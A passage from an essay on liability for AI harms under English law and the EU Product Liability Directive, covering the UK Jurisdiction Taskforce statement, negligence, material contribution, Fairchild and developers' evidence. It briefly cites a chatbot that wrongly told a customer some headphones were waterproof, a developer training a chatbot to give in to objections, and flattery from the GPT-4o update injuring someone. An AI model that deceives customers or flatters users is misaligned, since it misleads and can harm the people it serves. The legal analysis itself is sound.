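In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts supported by the Ministry of Justice, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues), a statement on how English law applies to harm from AI. It deals only with harm that nobody caused deliberately. The statement does not bind judges, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya predicts in *AI and liability* (2026) that they will find it persuasive.

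The Taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes between companies in the supply chain. If there is no contract, negligence will usually apply. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* explains how the Taskforce would distinguish between developers. The maker of a specialised tool, such as one that reads medical scans, may owe patients a duty of care if it should have known that errors were likely, harmful and hard for doctors to spot. The developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty for uses it could not have foreseen.

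For false statements, the Taskforce looks mainly at the business that presents a chatbot as speaking with its authority, so the shop whose chatbot wrongly told a customer that some headphones were waterproof would be the obvious defendant. Counterfactual NESS also picked out the shop, but only because the shop had instructed the chatbot to lie. If an honest shop's chatbot gave the same answer because its developer had trained it to give in to objections, the customer might still have a claim against the shop. The shop would then have to seek the money from the developer through their contract or a contribution claim.

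The Taskforce's hospital example separates liability from causal contribution even more clearly. A hospital can't delegate its duty to protect its patients. If it uses a faulty diagnostic tool, it may be liable to an injured patient even though it took every reasonable precaution, and it can then seek a contribution from the tool's developer. A measure of causal contribution would be useful for the hospital's claim against the developer but irrelevant to the patient's claim against the hospital.

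The final version of the statement also discusses material contribution. Mishcon de Reya say this principle applies when several parties each breach a duty and contribute to a single harm, but no one contribution was necessary or sufficient for it. *New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) reports the Taskforce's example of two waste plants, one run by people and the other by an AI system. The plants negligently discharge equal amounts into a river and together take the pollution above a threshold.

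That example doesn't quite fit the principle, because with only two plants, either the waste from one would have been enough by itself or the waste from both was necessary. The principle would fit three plants if the waste from any two would have been enough, as under the any-two rule for the GPT-4o update.

*You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) adds the condition that the damage would not have happened without the wrongdoers' collective action. This condition alone can't identify the contributors, because it would still be true if we added a supplier of harmless files to the group. Courts exclude such a supplier by requiring its contribution to be material, and the NESS test does so more precisely.

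Fairchild may be less help to people deceived by an AI system, because many false answers cause only financial loss. English courts have not applied its exception outside personal injury, as A&O Shearman note, although some lawyers argue that they should.

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for such cases. It would have made it easier for victims to obtain evidence and allowed courts to presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and the damage. Noto La Diega and Bezerra (2024), in *Can there be responsible AI without AI liability*, thought even this would not be enough, because large language models behave so unpredictably. The EU has since dropped the proposal.

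A broader law, the new Product Liability Directive, applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so a manufacturer can be liable for a defective AI system without having been negligent. British product liability law generally covers AI only when it is part of a physical product. Under the directive, a court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely, though the defendant may rebut this presumption. Companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable. The directive covers harm such as injury, property damage and loss of data, but a user who made a bad investment because they believed a false answer could not use it.

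### Who holds the evidence

When a model repeats a false claim from an unknown source in its training data, the problem appears similar to the asbestos exposure in Fairchild. Many documents could have taught the model the claim, and nobody can tell from the answer alone which of them did.

No experiment could have shown whether Barker would have become ill without his job in 1962, but a developer can, at least in principle, retrain a model without a supplier's documents. This difference may make courts reluctant to extend Fairchild, because Lord Rodger thought its exception should apply only when the current state of science left the cause uncertain. Retraining a frontier model may be far too expensive for a lawsuit, but that is a different obstacle from not knowing how to run the experiment.

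The developer also holds most of the evidence. It may have the training data, saved copies of the model and records of its tests, while the user has only a conversation. Asbestos companies, by contrast, were no better able than their former workers to find out whose fibre had started a cancer.

English law has a remedy for this imbalance that doesn't depend on Fairchild. If a claimant can't prove something because the defendant breached a duty, the court can judge the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. Mandagere reports the Taskforce's example of a developer that should have recorded its system's inputs but didn't. The Taskforce also expects experts to fill some gaps by experiment, for instance by running simulations with different inputs or safeguards. Retraining a smaller model would be evidence of this kind. An influence score might be too, though it would be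 much weaker if the dispute concerned a single document.

This seems a better approach to training data than a general rule of liability for increasing risk. A developer with good records could defend itself by running the experiment, and one that should have kept records but didn't would lose the benefit of the doubt. But the approach works only if the developer had a duty to keep the records. Without that duty, keeping fewer records may be safer for the developer. Ramakrishnan describes a similar incentive when a developer chooses how to release a model. If it publishes the weights, it has no logs of how people use the model, so victims of a cyberattack will find it harder to prove that the attacker used that model.

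It can be difficult to prove that a careless failure to run a test caused an injury, but American courts sometimes infer the cause. In Zuchowicz v United States, Judge Guido Calabresi ruled that if an act was negligent because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happened, a court may infer that the negligence caused it. Suppose a court found that OpenAI had been negligent in not testing the GPT-4o update for sycophancy, and that the update's flattery had injured someone. The court could then infer that the missing test was a cause, without knowing whether managers would have acted on a bad result.

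Neither allowance protects a data supplier when the developer has paid the users and wants some of the money back from the supplier. The developer is then trying to prove causation, and it can choose which attribution method to use and which results to present. The supplier would need access to the same model and training records to check the developer's figures. If a court ordered a contribution without giving the supplier that access, it would be relying on calculations by a party that benefits from making the supplier's share as large as possible.
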